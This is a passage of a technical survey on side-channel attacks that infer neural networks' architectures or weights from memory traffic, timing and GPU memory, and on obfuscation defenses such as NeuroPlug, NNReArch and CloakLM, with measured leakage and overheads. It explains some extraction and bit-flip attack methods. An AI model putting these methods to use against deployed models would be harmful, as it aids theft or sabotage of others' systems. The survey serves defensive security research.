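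They describe most earlier defenses with one equation. If $X$ is the true amount of data and $N$ is what the defense adds, the attacker observes

$$Y = X + N$$

$X$ is the same in every run, so averaging many runs gives $X$ plus a constant offset, which an attacker who knows the defense can subtract. For example, the first layer of VGG-16 reads an image of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If a defense adds 22,400 on average, the attacker's measurements average 172,928, and subtracting 22,400 gives the true size. Taking the minimum instead of the average works just as well if the attacker knows the smallest amount the defense can add.

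Even if the added amount is secret, the attacker knows from other networks that most layer sizes are a square number times a smaller number, such as 224² × 3, and can ignore totals that don't fit this form. DNNCloak hides some data as well as adding some, but Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that an attacker who knows the size of its buffer can correct for that too. They also recognized DNNCloak's dummy writes, as mentioned earlier, because the values never changed.

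### Compression and equal bins in NeuroPlug

NeuroPlug compresses the data, so that the attacker observes

$$Y = CX + N$$

where $C$ is the fraction that remains after compression. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that compression made layers between 1.5 and 40 times smaller, depending on the network and the layer. If an attacker removes the noise and finds that a layer wrote 100,000 bytes, the true size could be anything from 150,000 to 4 million. More measurements don't settle this, because they only give a better estimate of the compressed size.

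Multiplying by $C$ doesn't secure the method by itself, since an attacker who knew $C$ could divide by it. Shrivastava and Sarangi rely on $C$ depending on the network's own data, which even the chip's designers don't know. They also add random data to the first layer, where the attacker can choose the input and so might predict how well it compresses. The minimum amount of noise and the settings for its random part are stored with the encrypted network, so the owner can change them and a leak would expose only that network.

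The NPU divides each layer into tiles and processes them in a fixed order, first through all the channels at one position and then along the rows. It compresses the tiles and packs them into 60-kilobyte bins, leaving some space empty at random. Every bin takes the same time to process. The attacker therefore sees a long series of identical reads and writes, with no obvious change at a layer boundary. A shortcut, as in ResNet, is an exception because the NPU must reread an earlier layer's bins. Shrivastava and Sarangi acknowledge that this reveals that a shortcut exists, but expect its source to be hard to find.

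Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated the NPU with Timeloop and its memory with Ramulator, using ResNet-18, VGG-16 and AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. They report that DNNCloak was 15.48% slower than NeuroPlug, and that NeuroPlug was minimally slower than an unprotected NPU. But compression alone made the NPU 2.52 times as fast, so if NeuroPlug runs at about the original speed, its empty space and fixed timing cancel most of that gain. The extra circuits take up 1.58 square millimeters, which they call modest, although the original accelerator is only 5.5 square millimeters.

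They used several measures of leakage, two of which appear in the table below. Mutual information is how much the trace tells an attacker about a hidden quantity, and correlation is how closely the two rise and fall together. Lower is better for both, and the last row shows what a completely random trace would score:

| Defense | Data volume: mutual information | Data volume: correlation | Write-to-read distance: mutual information | Write-to-read distance: correlation |
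|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.859 | 0.807 |
| DNNCloak | 0.846 | 0.923 | 0.635 | 0.781 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.436 | 0.243 | 0.456 | 0.289 |
| Random trace | 0.234 | 0.211 | 0.324 | 0.298 |

(The write-to-read distance is the amount of other traffic between writing a piece of data and reading it back.) By these two measures, NeuroPlug leaks much less than the other two defenses, and its correlations are close to those of a random trace. Its mutual information for data volume is still almost twice that of a random trace, so the paper's conclusion that the leakage is very similar to random is a little generous. NeuroPlug and DNNCloak differed little on a third measure, Fisher information, which describes how precisely an attacker could estimate the hidden quantity.

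They also estimated how many architectures an attacker would have to try. For each layer, they ranked all the possible sizes from most to least likely and noted the position of the true size. They multiplied these positions together because an attacker can't check a single layer without training a whole network. The result was $10^{26}$ for AlexNet, $10^{70}$ for VGG-16 and $10^{196}$ for ResNet-18. Without compression, the figure for VGG-16 fell to $10^{26}$.

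These numbers apply to an attacker who guesses each layer separately. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are public, so a real attacker would try them first. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's simulated attack, the nine best networks built from NeuroPlug's traces were only 10% to 20% accurate on CIFAR-10, little better than guessing. Someone who ignored the traces and trained a well-known public network would do far better. So although NeuroPlug makes the trace nearly useless, an attacker can still guess a common architecture without it.

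Compression may also create a new leak. An ordinary network moves the same amount of data for every image, but some images compress better than others. NeuroPlug's traffic could therefore reveal something about a user's input, unless the random padding is large enough to hide the difference.

### What would work on an existing GPU

*TENNOR* (2026), which covers neural networks in protected hardware environments, distinguishes three sources of leakage: memory accesses inside the environment, accesses to encrypted memory outside it, and competition for shared hardware. ORAM, Liu and colleagues' shuffling, DNNCloak and NeuroPlug mainly deal with accesses to outside memory. A program that shares a GPU usually can't see individual memory addresses. It mostly measures competition for the hardware, or total traffic and time if it can read the GPU's counters.

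Hiding addresses does little against this observer. ORAM would slow every layer down, but a layer that needs twice as much data would still cause about twice as much traffic. Software could scatter a network's data across the GPU's memory, but the totals would stay the same, and the GPU would run slower because it is fastest when neighboring threads read neighboring addresses. Hiding addresses helps more against an observer who can tell which parts of the cache the network uses, since these depend on the addresses. Researchers have tried to prevent that kind of leak in language models by shuffling whole pages of GPU memory.

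The methods that change volume and timing are more useful, and software can imitate some of them. It could split a convolution by image region, as the Layer Divider does, and run each region as its own kernel. With 3 × 3 filters, each half of a 112-row image needs one extra row from the other half, so the two kernels together read only about 2% more input. They would also read the weights twice, unless the weights were still in the cache. Software can also keep part of a layer's output on the chip, as compilers already do when they fuse operations, although it has less control over a GPU's caches than DNNCloak has over its buffer.

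Software could also copy NeuroPlug's equal bins by dividing the network into kernels that all take about the same time and move about the same amount of data. DNN-Alias, a 2023 defense by Ahmadi and colleagues, makes a network's kernels more alike, but in their example the variation in clock cycles fell by only a third. Making the kernels identical would require a lot of dummy work. For instance, the pooling layers in Che and Wang's tests would need three times as many memory accesses per millisecond to match the convolutions.

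Compression is harder to move to a GPU. NeuroPlug's chip has separate circuits for it, so compressing the data takes no time away from the network. On a GPU, the compression software would take processor time from the network, and its extra kernels would appear in the trace. An ORAM controller like the one Ye and colleagues propose would also need new hardware, though it would occupy less than 2% of the area of a recent Intel processor.

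## Obfuscation by compilers, from schedules to binaries, 2022 to 2026

The compiler decides how a network runs, so it can change the side-channel trace without any new circuits. In 2021, Li and colleagues did this by editing the schedules that AutoTVM had found. *NNReArch* (Luo, Duan and colleagues, 2022) chose each layer's schedule to make an attacker's search longer. Most tools from 2023 on are instead meant to protect the model's file from someone who has a copy of it. Some also change the trace, while others leave it almost unchanged.

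### Different schedules for identical layers

Luo and colleagues ran networks on VTA, the accelerator that Rieber and colleagues used to test AutoTVM. They built it on a small FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, so their results were not measured on a GPU. Their attacker holds a probe near the chip and records its electromagnetic emissions. They mention that another tenant on a shared FPGA can take similar measurements with a sensor inside the chip, though at lower resolution.

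In each clock cycle, VTA multiplies numbers from 16 input channels by a 16 × 16 block of weights. A convolution appears in the trace as a burst of spikes followed by a quieter stall, and this pattern repeats until the layer ends. The layer's total time is

$$M \times (N \times w + S)$$

where $M$ is the number of repetitions, $N$ is the number of spikes in a burst, $w$ is the width of a spike and $S$ is the length of the stall. For a convolution from 256 to 256 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, $M$ and $N$ are both 16 without any optimization. The schedule changes these numbers. Splitting the input channels into two blocks halves $N$, for example, and using two threads halves $M$.

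The attacker therefore has to work out a layer's dimensions and its schedule together. Since the attacker knows how the accelerator is set up, they can run every plausible combination on their own board and look for a matching trace. Take the second convolution in VGG-19. The attacker knows from the first layer that it has 64 input channels on a 224 × 224 grid. That leaves two likely filter sizes, two output grid sizes, six ways to divide the height, six ways to divide the width, three ways to divide the input channels, and one or two threads:

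$$2 \times 2 \times 6 \times 6 \times 3 \times 2 = 864$$

The layer could have 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 output channels, which the schedule could divide in 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 ways respectively. These 15 combinations bring the total to 864 × 15 = 12,960 candidates.

Repeated layers are much easier to identify. VGG-19 has 16 convolutions but only nine different kinds, and AutoTVM gave identical layers identical schedules. An attacker who has identified the sixth convolution can therefore identify the seventh and eighth with one try each. NNReArch prevents this by giving each copy a different schedule, chosen from the fastest ones available. The first two columns below come from Luo and colleagues. The last column is a new calculation for an attacker who adapts to the defense.

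| Convolutions in VGG-19 | Candidates with AutoTVM | Candidates with NNReArch | NNReArch, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 24,552 | 24,552 | 24,552 |
| 4–5 | 10,260 | 26,240 | 26,240 |
| 6–8 | 22 | 48,000 | 17,600 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 10–12 | 12,962 | 38,880 | 14,256 |
| 13–16 | 5,763 | 23,040 | 6,624 |
| Total | 62,559 | 169,712 | 98,272 |

NNReArch multiplies the number of candidates by 2.71 and raises the total time of the convolutions from 1,670 to 1,721 milliseconds, or 3.06%. In bits, the gain is only

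$$\log_2 \frac{169{,}712}{62{,}559} \approx 1.4$$

The gain is this small because the candidate counts for the layers add up instead of multiplying. Each layer has its own part of the trace, so the attacker can find the right candidate for one layer before moving on to the next. If the attacker could only test a complete network, as Shrivastava and Sarangi assumed for NeuroPlug, the counts would multiply to about $4 \times 10^{63}$.

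A VGG-19 convolution takes about a tenth of a second on this chip. If testing each candidate took that long, NNReArch would lengthen the attack from just under two hours to about five. This estimate excludes the time to compile each candidate and repeat noisy measurements.

The adaptive attacker in the last column knows that NNReArch changes only the schedules. The seventh convolution still has the same dimensions as the sixth, so the attacker can try those dimensions first with every possible schedule. That takes at most 800 tries instead of 16,000, and the gain over AutoTVM falls to about 0.65 bits. Luo and colleagues found that only 395 of the 800 schedules compile for this kind of layer. They didn't run an extraction attack, so these figures are estimates of effort, not measured error rates.

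### Making one layer look like another

NNReArch also has a secure mode, in which some layers imitate others. It looks for a different layer that needs the same number of operations and whose burst pattern repeats equally often. In one example, a convolution from 256 to 256 channels on a 14 × 14 grid imitates one from 128 to 128 channels on a 28 × 28 grid. Both have 3 × 3 filters, and VTA needs the same number of steps for each:

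$$\frac{256 \times 256 \times 3^2 \times 14^2}{16 \times 16} = \frac{128 \times 128 \times 3^2 \times 28^2}{16 \times 16} = 451{,}584$$

With suitable schedules, both patterns repeat four times and the bursts have about the same length. The stalls still differ, so the program adds a pause of about 0.35 milliseconds to each stall of the real layer. The four pauses add about 1.4 milliseconds to a layer whose arithmetic takes at least 4.5 milliseconds. A layer can't imitate one with shorter stalls this way, because the program can only lengthen stalls.

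Luo and colleagues describe the two traces as indistinguishable, but by their formula each burst should have 16 spikes in the real layer and 8 wider ones in the layer it imitates. An attacker with a clear enough trace might be able to tell the layers apart by counting spikes.

For VGG-19, they disguised eight of the 16 convolutions, which raised the total time to 1,928 milliseconds, 15.42% more than with AutoTVM. They chose half the layers because this gives the most possible combinations, 12,870. An attacker who couldn't tell which layers were disguised would face up to 13.7 bits of added uncertainty. But the sixth convolution imitates a layer that turns a 56 × 56 grid into a 112 × 112 one, and the last imitates one that turns 7 × 7 into 14 × 14. An ordinary convolution doesn't enlarge its input, so an attacker who inferred these dimensions would probably realize that something was wrong.

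On a GPU, matching the operation count would probably fool only an observer who measures time. If the hardware moved each number once, the real layer in the first example would transfer about 690,000 numbers, including its weights, and the imitated layer about 348,000. An observer with memory counters could see the difference unless the program also added dummy traffic. Luo and colleagues expect their methods to extend to other hardware and side channels but tested only this setup.

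### False shapes in a model file

Many apps include a neural network that runs on the user's phone, and anyone who downloads the app can unpack it and copy the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that about half of the proposed defenses dealt with theft of intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attack papers did.

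A co-located observer has no copy of the file, so a defense that makes the file hard to read may not affect them. None of the papers in the rest of this section tested its tool against an observer who tries to infer the architecture from a trace. The conclusions about traces below are therefore inferences from how each tool works.

The clearest case is a tool from 2023 by Zhou, Gao and colleagues, in *ModelObfuscator*, a different group from the one behind ObfuNAS. It protects models in the TensorFlow Lite format, which is common on phones, and makes five changes:

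- It gives every layer a random name, so that "Conv2D" might become "Tozwyu".
- It moves the weights from the model file into the compiled library that runs the model.
- It replaces the recorded size of each layer's output with a false one.
- It adds false shortcuts.
- It adds false layers.

The tool also builds a modified library that ignores the false information in the file. If a convolution has 128 output channels but the file lists 3, the library still computes all 128, so the layer takes the same time and moves the same amount of data as before. Measuring the execution therefore still reveals the right size, even though reading the file gives the wrong one. In NeurObfuscator, by contrast, a widened layer computes the extra channels.

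Each false layer runs, but it does little more than create an output of a chosen size, which the library never uses. Zhou and colleagues tested ten models on an Intel Xeon processor and found that adding 30 false layers to each raised the average time per input from 108.7 to 110.2 milliseconds. That is 0.05 milliseconds per false layer, compared with about 2 milliseconds for an average real one. An observer who times each layer could probably discard any that short.

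With all five changes applied, including 20 false shortcuts and 20 false layers, the models took about 1% longer to run and used 20% more working memory, and their outputs didn't change. The defense worked well for its intended purpose. Three programs that convert models to other formats each worked on nine or ten of the original models but on none of the obfuscated ones.

An attacker who can record a program's internal data as it runs can recover much more. In November 2026, Song, Wang and colleagues used a tool that does this in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, and extracted 97.76% of the weights that ModelObfuscator was supposed to hide. They also measured a much larger slowdown, from an average of 209 to 335 milliseconds on six image classifiers. Their networks were for small images, so any fixed delay per layer would have taken up a larger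 share of the running time. They were also presenting a competing scheme, but the gap between 1% and 61% is too large to explain with confidence.

### Decoys for an outside optimizer

A company may want a specialist to make its network faster without learning its architecture. *PROTEUS* (Gao, Haghifam and colleagues, 2024) proposed cutting the network's graph into pieces of about 8 to 16 operations and mixing each piece with 20 realistic decoys. The specialist optimizes and returns all the pieces, and the owner discards the decoys and reassembles the real ones.

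With $n$ pieces and $k$ decoys for each, the specialist faces $(k+1)^n$ possible networks. For a ResNet cut into 10 pieces with 20 decoys each, this is $21^{10}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. The counts multiply, unlike in NNReArch, because the specialist has no trace to check each piece against.

Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize decoys. They assumed the attacker could use the strictest setting that never rejected a real piece, which favors the attacker. For the ResNet, the classifier rejected 45% of the decoys, which left about 12 options per piece and $6 \times 10^{10}$ networks in total. For BERT, a language model, it rejected 91% and left about 14 million networks. (The largest number of architectures in the main results is $1.23 \times 10^{23}$, below the abstract's figure of up to $10^{32}$.) The classifier judged each piece on its own, so an attacker who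 also checked which pieces fit together might do better.

The finished network was 8% slower on average than one optimized normally, and 12% slower at worst, on an NVIDIA A100 with the ONNXRuntime optimizer. With the Hidet optimizer, the average slowdown was 2%. The slowdown comes from the cuts, because the specialist can't fuse a convolution with an addition if they are in different pieces.

The decoys don't protect against a co-located observer because they are removed before the network runs. The cuts may have a small effect. Where a cut prevents the specialist from fusing operations, two kernels run instead of one, much as with NeurObfuscator's selective fusion. But this would happen only at the edges of some pieces, and every kernel would still compute part of the original network.

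### Disguising a compiled program

A compiler such as TVM turns a network into a binary, a program in machine code, but this doesn't keep the architecture secret from someone who has the binary. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2025), Zhong, Wu and colleagues at Purdue University began by protecting six networks with four general-purpose obfuscation tools. An improved version of an existing attack still recovered the type and dimensions of 98.5% of the functions.

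The attack works because these binaries are unusually regular. Each function normally contains one major operation, such as a convolution, and runs the same instructions for any input. An attacker can feed random numbers to one function, record the instructions that produce a single output number, and work out the formula for the whole layer.

The group's own tool, NeuroShield, makes three changes. The first affects execution by putting several major operations into one function, which TVM's usual fusion rules don't allow. In an image classifier, one function can contain up to three convolutions and the simpler operations between them. On a GPU, a single kernel that computed three convolutions would hide the boundaries between them from an observer who sees only the kernel's totals. Such a kernel would be difficult to write, though, because parts of the second convolution would have to wait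 for threads all over the GPU to finish the first. Zhong and colleagues tested NeuroShield only on an ordinary Intel processor.

The second change adds fake operations that normally don't run. The owner first feeds the training data through the network and records the range of one number in a layer's output, say 1.5 to 2.5. The new program runs the real next layer if the number is in that range, a fake addition if it is below 1.5, and a fake convolution if it is above 2.5. An attacker who feeds in random numbers will probably trigger the fake operations and recover the wrong formula.

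This trick would do little against a co-located observer who watches the network answer ordinary requests. Those requests nearly always follow the real path, so the trace would contain the real layers and a few quick checks. The fake operations also occasionally run by mistake. This happened with at most 0.46% of the test inputs for five of the networks, but with 4.04% for ESM, a model with a small training set, and ESM's accuracy fell from 89.31% to 85.96%. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the recorded range by about half to prevent such errors.

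The third change rearranges a layer's loops. A normal program finishes one output number before starting the next, but the rearranged one adds a little to every output number in turn. This changes the order in which the program uses memory, so, like a change of schedule, it should alter cache measurements without adding any arithmetic. It added almost no running time for five of the networks, but it increased the running time of ALBERT, a language model, by 145%, so the final version left it out.

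With the chosen changes, the networks took 7.8% to 36.1% longer to run, and the binaries were up to three times as large. The attack recovered only one of the 33 remaining functions in the image classifiers, but 201 of 426 in the language models, whose complicated connections limit how many operations the tool can combine. For the image classifiers, combining operations alone reduced the number of recovered functions to four, so most of the protection came from a change that affects execution. However, that protection was against someone analyzing the binary, and nobody has measured how much of it would remain against someone analyzing a trace.

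### Layers that run in the schemes of October and November 2026

KeyObf, by Song and colleagues, reuses ModelObfuscator's false names, shapes and layers. It also adds layers that affect the output and depend on a secret key, so the network gives wrong answers without the key. The owner multiplies one layer's weights and biases by a factor such as 0.2, which makes its output five times too small. A later layer has to multiply by 5 to correct this. The program contains only part of the correction, such as 0.25, and the user's key supplies the remaining factor of 20.

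If a clipped ReLU (one that also caps large values) comes between the two steps, the owner has to insert a new layer for the correction, followed by a second copy of the ReLU. This is similar to NeurObfuscator's deepening, except that the inserted layer rescales its input instead of copying it. An observer would see the new layer in the trace, but its equal numbers of input and output channels could reveal that it was inserted.

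KeyObf raised the average time from 209 to 391 milliseconds. The new layers probably account for little of this. Every network corrected the scaling in ten places, yet the added time grew from 125 milliseconds for ResNet-20 to 339 for ResNet-56. The modified library is a more likely cause because it runs every original layer, so its overhead would grow with their number. An attacker with the same app could measure that delay and allow for it. KeyObf did make the weights harder to steal, reducing the share that the recording tool extracted to 48.9%.

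In October 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that every device get a different version of the network, so that an attacker who unpacks the model on one phone and finds altered images that fool it can't use them against everyone else who has the app. Tsiatsikas and colleagues had found no papers on defending devices against altered-image attacks, although about a third of the attack papers dealt with them.

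This tool, VeilNN, changes the network itself, so its changes should appear in a trace. It splits layers by output channel, inserts layers in pairs, and adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out. For example, it could add two neurons with the same output, which the next layer multiplies by 5 and −5. It can also merge unrelated layers. Two fully connected layers with 64 inputs and 64 outputs each would become one layer with 128 of each, and the weights that would mix the two halves would be zero. An observer would see one large layer instead of two small ones, but the GPU would do twice as many multiplications.

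Zhang and colleagues compared the graphs of the original and altered networks and found that splitting changed them most, while inserting layers was among the changes with the least effect.

VeilNN also adjusts the weights, so it doesn't preserve the network's function exactly. At the recommended settings, this lowered accuracy by an average of 3.29%. In return, images that fooled one device's version failed to fool the others about half the time. The main results cover accuracy but not latency, so it is unclear how much the extra operations slow the network down.

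Having many versions doesn't stop a co-located observer from reading the one on their own machine. It might even help an observer who can collect traces from several machines, because any differences between the traces must come from the obfuscation. Zhang and colleagues recognize that an attacker could similarly recover the weights by comparing many devices, and they change the layers partly to make this harder.

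### Dummy operations against bit flips

In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) use dummy operations to protect a network from sabotage. Their attacker is an unprivileged program on the same machine that uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A few well-chosen flips in the weights or the program can ruin a network's accuracy, but random flips usually do nothing. To test this, they reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps (points where the program chooses between two paths) in OpenBLAS, a library for matrix calculations, while it ran ResNet-50. Only 85 of the changes lowered accuracy, and another 148 made the program crash or time out.

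ObfusBFA inserts a random number of dummy operations before the vulnerable parts of the network or program, which moves those parts to different positions in memory. An attacker who knows only the original positions will then probably flip harmless bits. Yan and colleagues say they repurposed the idea from defenses against side channels, and report that it adds very little latency.

Unlike those in NeurObfuscator, the dummy operations here don't need to pass for real layers, because the attacker already knows the original architecture. The attacker needs to work out the altered version, and every random choice makes that harder to guess. ReDLock's random choices helped less because the observer could read the altered version from the trace.

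Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the altered network or program, which may be a weakness. A co-located attacker might be able to count the dummy operations in a trace, then use that count to estimate how far the vulnerable bits have moved.

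## Large language models on shared servers, 2025 to 2026

Researchers designed most of the defenses described so far to protect image classifiers. Companies now most want to protect large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. The structure of these models and the software that runs them change what a co-located observer can learn and what an owner needs to hide.

### How transformers change the problem

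A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to its input, like a ResNet shortcut. A model with 8 billion weights typically has about 32 blocks, all the same size.

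A large language model has much less architecture to discover than an image classifier. An observer who works out the dimensions of one block and counts the blocks knows nearly all of it. Many companies also start from a public model, such as one of the Llama or Qwen families, and train it further. An observer who identifies the public model can download its architecture.

The trace is less regular, though, because it depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. Then, in the decode phase, it produces one token at a time and goes through all its blocks again for each one. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports about 19,000 kernel launches while a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, answered one prompt. A typical image classifier in Hu and colleagues' experiments needed 65 to 1,500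 kernels.

A busy service also processes many requests together, and the size of this batch changes with traffic. Gu and colleagues could count the tokens in an answer only when the model handled one request at a time. With a larger batch, an observer might see several answers end without knowing which prompt each belonged to.

Fusion hides more than it used to, because serving software now usually computes attention in one kernel instead of several. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined mixture-of-experts models, in which each block has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In software that launched every expert separately, the timing depended on which experts ran. In vLLM, a widely used serving program with fused kernels, all 360 recorded decode steps launched the same sequence of 216 kernels.

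Serving software can also use CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of kernels once and replays it. The CPU doesn't have to launch each kernel separately, so an observer can't learn the order of the layers from the launch commands. But the kernels still run one after another on the GPU, and replaying them doesn't hide how long they take. Replaying also repeats the same obfuscation in every run until the software records a new sequence.

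### Scrambling memory with CloakLM

Kunal Jain, Seokjin Go and Divya Mahajan of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed *CloakLM*, published in June 2026, to protect a language model's weights. They consider a company that runs its model on rented servers and trusts their operating system, drivers and serving software, but not the hardware and machines around them.

The attacker might put a probe on PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the GPU, or access the GPU's memory from another machine or another GPU in the same data center. Unlike a co-located observer, this attacker can copy the weights, but has no record of which bytes belong to which layer.

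That record is normally easy to reconstruct because PyTorch and vLLM load the layers in order and put each one in a long, unbroken stretch of memory. In Jain and colleagues' example, successive layers start exactly the same distance apart. CloakLM disrupts this pattern in three ways.

CloakLM's first defense is to fill the PCIe connection with harmless reads and writes. This leaves less idle capacity for an attacker to use, as the existing attack TunnelS does to copy the GPU's memory without interrupting the model. The model's weights cross the connection once, when the model starts, and then stay in the GPU's memory. In the team's measurements, loading a model used at most 6 of the 32 gigabytes per second available, and the connection was much less busy afterwards.

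It also loads the layers in random order and gives them random positions in the program's own address space, so someone watching the weights arrive can no longer assume that the first layer to arrive is the first in the network. Near-identical blocks help the defender here, because the size of a set of weights may reveal that it belongs to an attention part, but not which of the 32.

The third change rearranges the data in the GPU's memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations in units called pages, here 2 megabytes each. CloakLM assigns the pages to random physical locations and updates the translation, so the program's virtual addresses stay the same. It can repeat this while the model is in service. Unlike oblivious RAM, which moves data after every request, CloakLM moves pages only occasionally and isn't designed to hide which ones the GPU reads.

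### Cost and measured protection

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and two versions of Qwen 3 (14 and 30 billion). They measured how much of the virtual memory was backed by neighboring physical pages:

| Model | Contiguous by default | Contiguous with CloakLM | Time per shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one GPU | 91.41% | 2.38% | 1.58 seconds |
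| Qwen 3 14B, one GPU | 95.57% | 1.57% | 1.61 seconds |
| Qwen 3 14B, two GPUs | | | 2.81 seconds |
| Qwen 3 30B, two GPUs | | | 2.95 seconds |

Between shuffles, the models ran as fast as before in both prefill and decode. This is plausible because a language model reads gigabytes of weights in large chunks, so the location of each 2-megabyte page hardly affects speed.

The shuffles themselves take time. The team found stable performance when the software shuffled once every 1,500 iterations, where an iteration is one pass through the model. If an iteration takes 20 milliseconds, for example, 1,500 of them take 30 seconds, and a 1.6-second shuffle would add about 5%. Requests that arrived during a shuffle would also have to wait for it to finish. An owner who shuffles only at startup avoids both delays.

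The extra PCIe traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-weight model and 35.5 seconds to that of the largest. Jain and colleagues give this as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but their figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion weights, or about 0.55 seconds per gigabyte if each weight takes two bytes. The time an attacker would need to copy 48 gigabytes also rose about tenfold, from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes, which is still short for a model that may stay on the same server for weeks. The slowdown might matter more if combined with frequent shuffles, because pages that move during the copying could appear twice or not at all.

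To test the page shuffling, the team copied the GPU's memory as TunnelS does and tried to reassemble the model. Their simulated attacker knew the architecture and had one example of a correct input and output. It joined neighboring pages into segments, then reordered the segments until the model gave the right output. In about eight hours, the attacker recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model without CloakLM, but could not recover even a 64-megabyte model with it.

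A 64-megabyte model fills only 32 pages, but the number of ways to order them is

$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

so trying them one by one was never going to work. The test is weaker evidence about an attacker who looks at what the pages contain. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, for example, most of its weights may have changed only slightly. The attacker could compare each page with the public weights to find out where it belongs. Jain and colleagues didn't test an attack of this kind. They say that their goal is to make theft more expensive, not impossible, and that attackers may eventually find ways around the defense.

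The PCIe test is further from a real attack on a language model. It was based on Hermes, an attack that rebuilds a network from the data crossing the PCIe connection. Hermes requires special hardware, so the team recorded the transfers in software and generated the traffic that a probe would have seen. The victim was a small convolutional network that sorted images into two classes. The copy recovered from undefended traffic had an accuracy of about 0.9. Shuffling the layers reduced this to about 0.5, which is chance level for two classes. The simulated attack assumed that the layers would arrive in order, and the team didn't train it on shuffled traffic.

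### Why CloakLM leaves the architecture exposed

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against an attacker who already knows the model's architecture. They explain that earlier work has often inferred the architecture from memory traces, kernel launches or a model's inputs and outputs, so they wanted a defense that didn't depend on hiding it. This approach is sensible for a company whose model has a public architecture and secret weights.

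CloakLM gives almost no protection against the observer described in the earlier sections. Like other ways of hiding addresses, it leaves each kernel's total traffic the same, and the unchanged latency suggests that the timing hardly changes either. The shuffling might confuse someone who monitors particular parts of the cache, but the team didn't test this.

### Leaks between customers in 2026

Several studies from 2026 measured what one customer can learn about another's language model. They mostly identified a known model or estimated the length of a text, and none reconstructed an unknown architecture layer by layer.

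When two programs share a GPU, one can use timing to detect small differences in the other. In a paper that appeared in November, Fu and colleagues adapted Kim and colleagues' timing method to distinguish two versions of a model that differed only in a hidden instruction. In their main test, they identified the right version 94% of the time. The attacker had to know both versions and the task in advance, and the software had to launch each expert separately. The measurements also raised the model's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an owner would probably notice.

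A stronger form of separation is NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, which divides a GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors, cache and memory. Gu and colleagues found that kernel launches in one part still slightly delayed certain memory reads in another. They used these delays to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an average F1 score of 94%. The attack worked on NVIDIA's H100 and H200, but not on the older A100 and A30, where kernel launches didn't cause these delays.

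Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found another leak between MIG parts, on the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The two customers share the mechanism that moves data between the module's two memories. An observer could use delays in that mechanism to distinguish language models with about 90% accuracy and to estimate prompt length to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a security issue, partly because the leaked information is coarse. That is fair if the secret is the weights, but less reassuring for a company that wants to hide which model it uses or how long its customers' prompts are.

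Separate GPUs can affect each other if they share main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (November 2026), a different group from the one behind KeyObf, showed this in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. A program on one GPU timed its own reads from main memory, which slowed down when a model on another GPU wrote to many different pages. The delays revealed how long the model spent on each answer, and so roughly how many tokens it produced. In controlled tests, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of up to 0.99, where 1 means a perfect match in order. However, the method separated consecutive requests in only about two thirds of the trials, and it failed when requests were less than about a second apart.

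### Bursty traffic and tested mitigations

The models that leaked in the cross-GPU study kept some of their weights in main memory because they didn't all fit on the GPU, or the team had chosen to store them there. They therefore exchanged data with main memory almost constantly. (CloakLM's extra traffic would be harder to add to such a server. One model moved about 58 gigabytes per second to the GPU, so its PCIe connection was far from idle.)

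Song, Cao and colleagues also tested a more typical production setup that used vLLM with LMCache, a program that stores intermediate results from earlier tokens in main memory. They tried four workloads, including a continuous batch of 48 requests, and scored how well an observer could tell when the model was active. All four scores were between 0.495 and 0.497, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

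Peak traffic doesn't explain this. With 48 requests, the model wrote up to 8.47 gigabytes per second, a rate that leaked in other tests when sustained. But it wrote in bursts of about 16 milliseconds separated by pauses, and the median rate was close to zero. In a separate experiment with artificial traffic, the team found no measurable leak below an average of about 2 gigabytes per second.

The experiments did not establish whether the pauses or the low average mattered more. A continuous stream of 50 gigabytes per second scored 0.85, while bursts with the same peak scored 0.54 but averaged only 8 gigabytes per second. When both types of traffic averaged 8 gigabytes per second, the continuous stream scored 0.57 and the bursts 0.54, too close to settle the question. Four copies of the model running together had fewer pauses overall, but they still averaged only 0.85 gigabytes per second and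 didn't leak.

This helps many existing services, but only against leaks through main memory. Low traffic to main memory doesn't stop a program on the same GPU from measuring other signals.

The two November studies also tested ways to reduce the leaks:

| Mitigation | Without it | With it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate MIG parts (Fu and colleagues) | Model's activity visible | No activity detected | Not measured |
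| Padding activity to a constant level (Fu and colleagues) | 77% accuracy | 51% accuracy | 108% more active cycles |
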